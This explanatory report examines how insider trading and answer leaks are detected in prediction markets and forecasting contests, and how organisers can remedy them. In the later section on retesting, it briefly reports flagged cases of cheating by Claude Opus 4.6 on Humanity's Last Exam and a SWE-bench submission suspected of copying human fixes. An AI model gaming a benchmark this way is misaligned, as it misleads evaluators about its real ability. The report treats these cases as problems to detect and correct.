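The timing criterion may also raise the win rate. Mitts explains in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that it picks out trades made very close to a market's expiry. By then the outcome is often nearly clear, and a trader who pays 90 cents for a contract should win about 90% of the time. A study by Joshua Della Vedova, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, usually because they bought after prices had moved. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without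 the prices the traders paid.

Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to estimate what luck would produce, and found that the flagged pairs' win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance. But the screen selects partly for profitability, which itself raises the win rate. If they reran the whole screen on each shuffled dataset, including the profitability criterion, the shuffled pairs would get the same boost, and the remaining gap would be evidence of inside knowledge. If they shuffled only the results of pairs already flagged, that boost would be mistaken for evidence of inside knowledge.

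The published gap of 60 standard deviations fits either version. If the pairs were independent, one standard deviation would be about 0.1 percentage points, so the random win rate would be near 64% and selection would account for much of the 69.9% win rate. But accounts that bet on the same event win or lose together, which makes the standard deviation larger. If it were 0.33 points, the random win rate could be 50%.

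Mitts and Ofir say the $143 million is almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen counts only purchases, ignores positions below $500 and misses traders who deliberately bet small amounts. But the total is not an estimate of what insiders made, because it also includes profits from luck and legitimate research. A screen that looks for profit picks up lucky winners, and Mitts counts the traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 US election as informed. Mitts describes the method as "just a statistical screen".

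A researcher can avoid the circularity by choosing pairs without looking at their profits, then checking whether the pairs won more often than their prices implied. If the average purchase price was 40 cents, implying a 40% win rate, and 55% of the pairs won, selection on profit could not explain the difference.

### Separating skill from luck

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues studied accounts instead of pairs in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026). Their data covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading on 98,906 events between 2023 and 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the method in detail.

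The researchers kept each account's events, prices, bet sizes and timing, but randomly switched the direction of its bets. They switched all of an account's bets on one event together, so that related contracts didn't count as separate successes. They repeated this 10,000 times per account and called an account skilled if its real profit was higher than its profit in at least 95% of the random versions.

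Suppose an account bets the same amount at 50 cents on ten unrelated events and wins nine. Only about 1% of random versions would do at least as well, so the account counts as skilled. If it wins seven, about 17% would do at least as well, so it counts as lucky.

The researchers classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled. This share alone is weak evidence of skill, since the test could label up to 5% of accounts skilled even if none were. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the accounts that looked skilled on one random set of events also looked skilled on the rest, compared with about 5% expected from luck. The skilled accounts' trades also predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. The researchers therefore attribute the market's accuracy to "an informed minority", as quoted in Futurism's *Crowd Control*.

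Skilled traders are not necessarily insiders. Nechepurenko points out that the skilled group can include people who read injury reports quickly, model the weather or exploit price differences between platforms. Sports alone made up about 35% of trading volume. Testing each subject separately would help, but many accounts would then have too few bets to judge. Profit is an even poorer guide to skill, because the lucky accounts, 29% of all accounts, made about 69% of all gains.

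The test also can't catch a trader who uses secret information only once. If a trader wins a single bet at 50 cents, half of the random versions win it too. The main analysis required at least ten events per account. The researchers' method classed as lucky three accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal.

To find such people, Gómez-Cram and colleagues added a separate rule that flags accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped trading once the event resolved, and had at least $1,000 in both trading volume and profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758.

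The flagged accounts' bets strongly predicted the outcomes, but this is largely circular, because an account that bet on the wrong side would not have made the $1,000 profit that the rule requires. The three Maduro accounts are also a poor test. One made $409,882, within a dollar or so of the profit that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke, which suggests that the rule can catch a real case. But the researchers used the Maduro case to motivate the rule, and nobody has published a check of how many of the other accounts belonged to insiders. As Nechepurenko notes, the rule can also flag newcomers drawn by a big news story, people who open accounts to collect promotional rewards, and traders who use a new account for each event to protect their privacy.

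### Price impact and one-sided trading on Kalshi

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, looked for informed trading without identifying any accounts. They used 41.6 million Kalshi trades in two kinds of market. Single-name markets concern one company or person, such as whether a chief executive will leave. Broad-based markets concern things like inflation or the price of Bitcoin, where few people are likely to have decisive inside information.

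Bartlett and O'Hara's first measure, Kyle's lambda, is how far the price moves for a given excess of buying over selling. If buying exceeds selling by 1,000 Yes contracts in each of two markets, and the price moves from 50 to 53 cents in one and from 50 to 51 in the other, the first has the greater price impact. A lasting impact suggests that the trades carried information. They measured price impact over five-minute intervals, in log-odds, and found that it was clearly greater in single-name markets and that almost none of it reversed.

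The difference shrank by about 70% in the most actively traded markets but remained statistically significant. Price impact can also be misleading. Weather markets had an even higher average impact than single-name markets, but this came from trades that pushed prices away from the eventual answer.

The second measure, VPIN, tracks how one-sided trading has been. The researchers divided each market's trades into blocks of $500. If traders spend $400 on Yes and $100 on No, the imbalance is (400 − 100) / 500, or 0.6. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 20 blocks. The researchers checked whether VPIN predicted losses in the next block for market makers, the traders whose standing offers other people accept.

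Trading always becomes one-sided once the answer is obvious, so the analysis includes only blocks with average prices between 30 and 70 cents. The table shows results for the least and most one-sided fifths of blocks in single-name markets.

| Recent trading | Market makers' average result per block | Blocks on which they lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Least one-sided fifth | $41 profit | 43.1% |
| Most one-sided fifth | $12 loss | 51.7% |

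In broad-based markets, one-sided trading did not predict losses. For example, everyone may buy Yes when Bitcoin's price rises, but the price can fall again before the contract resolves.

This is good evidence that one-sided trading carries information about companies and people, but one-sided trading is a weak sign of a leak in any particular market. In the most one-sided fifth, markets resolved Yes 35.9% of the time after heavy buying of Yes and 22.0% after heavy buying of No. Someone who treated heavy buying of Yes as proof of a leaked Yes would have been wrong almost two times in three. The relationship was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a test that allowed for blocks from the same market sharing an outcome.

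Bartlett and O'Hara count trading on one's own research as informed trading. In one of their examples, from January 2026, traders were betting on whether anyone would say "Warner Bros" on a Netflix earnings call. A co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes rose to about 90 cents. Some traders, who had listened to the public call and read Kalshi's rules carefully, then realised that the rules required the exact phrase. Over 40 minutes, purchases of No outnumbered purchases of Yes by about three to one, and the price of Yes fell below 40 cents.

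### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an organiser screens 100,000 pairs, each made up of one account and one market, and 500 of them involve insiders. If the screen flags 60% of those 500 pairs and 1% of the rest, it flags 300 pairs that involve insiders and 995 that don't. Only 23% of the 1,295 flagged pairs involve insiders, because such pairs were rare among those screened.

The share depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

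| Situation | Insiders flagged | Others flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 300 | 995 | 23% |
| Only 50 insiders among the 100,000 pairs | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Screen wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Second, independent check that passes 60% of insiders and 5% of others | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| Original screen, used only on 5,000 pairs that include 250 insiders | 150 | 48 | 76% |

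The last row describes the easiest improvement for most organisers. If they have already listed the questions that insiders could know about, they can screen only those, although they will miss insiders on other questions.

A second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. Account age and concentration on one event are not independent, since a famous event attracts many new users who bet on nothing else. A record that the person worked for D would add more evidence. Nechepurenko suggests combining account scores for each subject with the Information Leakage Score for the market, then having a person review what remains. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this would leave.

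The reviewer should look at an account's whole history, because a large winning bet looks less suspicious if the same person regularly makes large bets and often loses. In November 2026, the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate elections. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) found that the trader had a much broader trading history, which suggested other explanations.

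### Screens that work before the answer is known

Mitts and Ofir's full screen works only after a market resolves, because it needs each trader's profit. Both of Gómez-Cram and colleagues' methods also work only after resolution. An organiser can use all three to help correct a ranking or investigate a trader, but not to warn anyone who is about to trade.

While a market is open, an organiser can check an account's age, bet size, funding and concentration on one outcome. The organiser also knows how soon the scheduled deadline is, but not how soon the news will arrive. One-sided trading can also be measured during this time. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated one such measure, VPIN, using only earlier trades so that a market maker could use it live. VPIN requires accurate records of who started each trade. Kalshi publishes these records, but *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that errors in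 classifying Polymarket trades severely distort the measure.

Some traders already seem to watch for insiders. In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), a nonprofit research group, examined 78,496 long shots, or bets on unlikely outcomes. It identified 152 accounts in military markets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that more than half of all accounts with this profile placed their first long shot within two days of the account opening. Because the profile selects accounts partly for winning, it includes some lucky gamblers.

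*More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026) reports that the suspicious bets attracted copycats and that foreign adversaries could read the same signals. Copying also makes screening harder, because someone who copies an insider within minutes makes nearly the same winning trade without knowing the secret.

Platforms can combine live alerts with information that outsiders lack, such as names and payment details. In 2026, Kalshi introduced a system that scores new contracts for insider risk and gives a higher score if the outcome depends on one person. Polymarket has investigated "dozens" of bets related to the midterm elections and referred at least two cases to the CFTC, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). The number of referrals comes from an anonymous source.

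### Contests without money

A forecasting tournament has no bets, profits or funding to examine, but the organiser knows when each account opened, which questions it has answered and when it changed each forecast. The closest equivalent of a large bet is a sudden, extreme update. Moving a forecast from 60% to 75% changes the log-odds by 0.69, while moving it from 60% to 99% changes them by 4.19.

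An organiser could flag any account that is less than two weeks old, has answered no more than two questions and shifts a forecast by at least 3 in log-odds without public news. But many beginners give extreme forecasts because they are overconfident, so the organiser needs to know how often such forecasts are right when nobody has inside information.

Suppose new accounts make 40 such updates, each on a different question about an AI launch, and 34 are right. On similar questions with few possible insiders, 60% of such updates are right. The 85% success rate on the launch questions is about 3.2 standard errors higher, which is good evidence that some of the accounts had better information. It doesn't show which accounts did, since about 24 of the 40 updates would have been right anyway.

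The organiser should write down the rule for flagging accounts before the questions open and save the resulting list before the answers are known. Otherwise, the organiser can easily notice the newcomers who were right and forget those who were wrong. Publishing the exact rule would help insiders avoid it, so the organiser can publish only its hash until the questions resolve.

### Splitting bets and passing tips

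An insider who knows roughly how a screen works can often avoid it. Someone with $20,000 could bet about $488 from each of 41 accounts and stay below Mitts and Ofir's $500 minimum. An insider could also get around Gómez-Cram and colleagues' rule for new accounts by opening an account a month early and placing a few ordinary bets.

Funding records can link all 41 accounts if their money came from one wallet. If the insider instead sends money to each account through a large exchange, each account's funding may look like that of many other customers. A tournament organiser can look for accounts that share a device or submit the same forecasts within minutes, but classmates on a university network may do the same.

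Trading on a tip is harder to detect because the person who receives it may have an old account with a long history of large bets. If many people receive the same tip, their trades may still be noticeably one-sided, as happened when fraternity members bet against Jeff Bezos attending the Super Bowl.

Even that leak is hard to see in the market's totals. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that market makers lost money to the early informed bets but still made $29,274 overall, because other traders kept paying too much for Yes. A tournament organiser would have even less evidence if the engineer told one experienced forecaster about M's launch. That forecaster could move from 60% to 85% over several days, just as a careful reader of public news might.

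## What to do with the results once a leak is found

By the time an organiser finds a leak, some participants may already have used it. The organiser often can't identify them all, but still has to decide which forecasts count.

Suppose a forecasting contest includes three questions about how developer D's model M will score on three benchmarks. The questions are open throughout June, and the evaluator will publish all three scores at the end of the month. On 22 June a participant tells the organiser that a draft of the evaluator's report is circulating.

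The organiser should first save anything that could change or disappear, such as the full forecast history, the page with the draft, the server logs and the messages that passed the draft on. For an AI benchmark, this includes the test files and records of everything the model did. The organiser should also delay awarding prizes. Kalshi had frozen both traders' accounts in the two insider cases it announced in February 2026, and neither trader had withdrawn any profits.

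Next, the organiser should find the earliest time the draft could have reached an outsider and the time by which it certainly had. Here, the logs show that someone at the evaluator put the draft on an unprotected web page on the evening of 10 June. The first known message containing the scores dates from the evening of 20 June. The timing of forecast changes, like that of market price changes, is a poor guide to when the leak happened.

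The organiser can then compare the logs with the list of people who were allowed to see the report, and ask those people whom they told. The organiser should apply a remedy only after these checks, using a rule written before the contest, and then publish the steps they took.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cut all forecasts at the leak | The organiser can date the leak, and either answer could have leaked equally easily | Discards honest updates made later |
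| Remove only informed participants | There is evidence of who had access | Misses people they told |
| Annul the question | The leak has no reliable date, or came soon after the question opened | Discards good early forecasts |
| Rerun the test on fresh items | The participants are AI models and new items are ready | New scores may not be comparable with old ones |
| Publish results with and without the affected part | Almost always | Doesn't decide who wins |

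### Cutting forecasts at the leak

Moving the close back to before the leak suits the three benchmark questions because low scores could have leaked as easily as high ones. But on a question about whether D will release M by a deadline, a release date can leak only if there is a release, so moving the close back gives forecasters a reason to understate the probability.

Annulling such questions causes the same problem. Suppose M has a 60% chance of coming out in time, half of all releases leak, and the organiser annuls every leaked question. The question then has a 30% chance of counting as a Yes and a 40% chance of counting as a No, so the best forecast to submit is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. If only one release in 20 leaks, the best forecast is 59%, which is close enough to the true 60% to accept.

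A prediction market can make a similar cut by paying everyone the last price before the news. Kalshi had such a rule for a market on Ali Khamenei leaving office as Iran's supreme leader, though its purpose was to stop people profiting from a death, not to correct a leak. According to the terms quoted in *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, Kalshi would pay out at the last price before the death if Khamenei left office solely because he died. If that price was unsuitable, a committee would set a fair value.

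In practice, the cut-off was unclear. Trading continued as rumours of Khamenei's death spread, and Kalshi issued a clarification that tied the payout to "confirmed reports" of it. InGame pointed out that traders could apparently still move the settlement price until confirmation came. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* reports that Kalshi settled the market at 39.5%, although it had posted that the odds had reached 68%.

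Kalshi refunded all fees, and its chief executive said it had also reimbursed net losses, which the rules did not require. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, some traders disputed that they had been fully compensated, and many complained about the delay between the first rumours and the pause in trading. A rule for leaks should therefore specify which event sets the cut-off and how the organiser will determine when it happened. In a market, the rule should also use the average price over the hour before the cut-off instead of the last trade price.

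### Annulling a question or correcting its answer

Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question was underspecified or one of its assumptions failed. It doesn't score forecasts in either case. Contestants should expect some annulments, since Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI bots. A leaked question may have clear facts and clear wording, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. An organiser who wants to annul questions for leaks should therefore put that in the rules.

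Metaculus can also re-resolve a question if it discovers that the answer was wrong given the information available at the time. A leak is not a reason to re-resolve a question, because it doesn't change what happened.

A free contest can just recalculate its scores, but corrections are harder once money has been paid out. After Kalshi settled some contracts on American football teams' win totals incorrectly, it first refunded the stakes of people who should have won, then decided to pay them in full. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* presumes that Kalshi had already paid the losing side as winners. If so, it paid out twice.

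A market can't easily cancel a contract that people have traded at many prices. In the dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance, Kalshi paid 74 cents to holders of No and 26 cents to holders of Yes, according to the law firm Steptoe. One trader who had backed Yes asked for about $3,700 in damages.

Organisers can also drop the leaked part of a test. In late 2019, 3,614 teams competed on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, to predict the energy use of buildings at 16 sites. According to *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020), the organisers used data that was already public for the public leaderboard during the contest but left it out of the final scores, which decided the prizes. Contestants then found another site's supposedly private data online, and the organisers removed that site from the final scores too.

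The winning team's error was 1.231 and the runner-up's 1.232, so one leaked site could easily have decided who got $10,000 rather than $7,000. Dropping the site didn't undo any benefit from training on its data, but the rules required contestants to share outside data with everyone. Many contestants were still frustrated that public data had made the leaderboard less useful. Miller and colleagues advise future organisers to avoid such data, or at least disclose it at the start.

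### Removing only the people who knew

The organiser can remove insiders and keep everyone else's work, but needs evidence that the insiders had the answer, not just that they did well. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team checked how often the code in each submission exactly matched the human fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the average was 6.7% and the maximum was 13%, excluding one suspicious submission that matched 78.7% of the time (SWE-bench, 2025). A threshold of 50% would flag only that submission. A threshold of 10% would also flag at least one that the team had not called suspicious. Some short fixes probably have only one natural solution, so an honest submission could match them exactly.

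If forecasters are scored relative to the crowd, an organiser who removes an insider also has to recalculate everyone else's scores. In a market, the other traders have lost money to the insider. After Van Dyke's arrest over the Maduro bets, Polymarket and Kalshi talked about discipline and cooperation with the authorities but not about refunds, according to Money's *Will Polymarket Refund Users After Soldier's Insider Trading Arrest?*.

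### Testing again

An AI model can take a new test if the organiser has one ready. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisers should treat a test as leaked as soon as they put it online or send it to a model. It recommends contests that use new data, such as the Konwinski Prize, which freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on coding problems collected during that time. Everyone who wrote the paper has worked at Kaggle, which hosts such contests, but the argument for new data doesn't depend on who runs the test.

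A small fresh test is too imprecise to correct a score for a small leak. If a model solves 70% of 200 new items, the standard error is about 3.2 points, which is too large to tell whether a leak added one point to the old score. It is more precise to block the leak and rerun only the affected items, as Anthropic did for its team of agents on BrowseComp.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of how to disclose a correction. A list of changes near the front gives the date, the old and new scores, and the reason for each correction. On 17 February, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% because improved software had flagged three more cases of cheating. When it corrected the BrowseComp scores in March, it disclosed that it had rechecked only the best of the single-agent setups. The scores for the other setups may therefore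 still be slightly too high.

### When the remedy changes the winner

In the June contest, Ana and Ben each answer 40 questions, including the three that leaked. The organiser averages their daily Brier scores on each question, and lower scores are better. On the 37 unaffected questions, Ana averages 0.170 and Ben 0.174. On each leaked question, Ana gives the correct answer a 60% probability all month. Ben also starts at 60%, then moves to 90% on 13 June and 99% on 21 June.

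Suppose the organiser decides that the leak happened on the evening of 20 June. Over the first 20 days, Ben's score on each leaked question is

$$\frac{12 \times 0.16 + 8 \times 0.01}{20} = 0.100$$

compared with 0.067 over the whole month. Ana scores 0.16 either way.

| Treatment of the three questions | Ana's average | Ben's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 0.1693 | 0.1660 | Ben |
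| Cut them after 20 June | 0.1693 | 0.1685 | Ben |
| Drop them | 0.1700 | 0.1740 | Ana |

However, the organiser doesn't know for certain that the leak happened on 20 June. The draft was on an unprotected page from the evening of 10 June, so the organiser should repeat the calculation for the dates in between. Ana's average stays at 0.1693 for all of them.

| Forecasts cut at the end of | Ben's average | Leader |
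|---|---|---|
| 10 or 12 June | 0.1730 | Ana |
| 14 June | 0.1713 | Ana |
| 16 June | 0.1701 | Ana |
| 18 June | 0.1692 | Ben, by 0.00005 |
| 20 June | 0.1685 | Ben |

The winner here depends on how much credit Ben gets for moving to 90% on 13 June. He may have found the draft, or he may have tried a public preview of M and judged it well, which is the skill the contest is meant to reward. If Ana had led on every date, the organiser wouldn't need to know exactly when the leak happened.

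Even without the leak, the contest could not show who was better. If the difference between their scores typically varies by about 0.10 from question to question, the standard error of the average difference over 37 questions is about 0.016, four times Ana's lead of 0.004. They would need about 2,400 questions for that lead to be statistically significant. The organiser can still award the prize under the rules, but shouldn't present the result as evidence that the winner is the better forecaster.

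### A rule written in advance

An organiser who sees these tables before choosing a remedy can pick the one that makes a particular entrant win, perhaps without meaning to. To avoid this, the rules could include the following.

> If an answer leaks publicly, we will close the question at once and count the forecasts in the last hourly snapshot before the leak. If we discover a private leak and either answer could have leaked equally easily, we will discard all forecasts made from the earliest plausible time of the leak onward. We will annul the question if that leaves less than a quarter of the scheduled period or if we can't date the leak. If one answer was more likely to leak than the other, we will discard forecasts in this way only if the leak came less than two days before the event. Otherwise we will keep the question and publish the ranking with and without it. We will remove participants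 from the ranking only if we have evidence that they had the leaked information, not because their forecasts were accurate. Someone who has not seen the scores will decide which of these rules applies.

Under item 2, the organiser stops scoring the three questions at the end of 10 June, and Ana wins. This may be unfair to Ben, who loses credit for work that could have been honest. But the same cutoff applies to everyone, and it doesn't imply that Ben cheated. Removing everyone whose forecasts moved sharply towards the right answer after 10 June would be worse, because it would punish the people who were best at reading public news.

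The rule must also account for forecasters who report leaks only when they are losing. Annulling a question lets them discard bad forecasts, just as cancelling a forecast after a tip would. A losing forecaster could post a stolen answer publicly to get the question annulled. Ending the scoring period at the leak largely removes this temptation, because bad forecasts made before the leak still count.

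The 24-hour deadline for reporting inside information should apply to leaks too. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints about a question's wording if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. A similar standard makes sense for late reports of leaks, but the organiser should still act on a late report if the logs confirm the leak.

For the June contest, the organiser should publish both possible leak dates, the evidence for each, the number of people known to have had access, and the standings under each treatment. The organiser should also state that they don't know whether Ben saw the draft. They should keep the original standings online, marked as superseded, so that anyone who has quoted them can see what changed.
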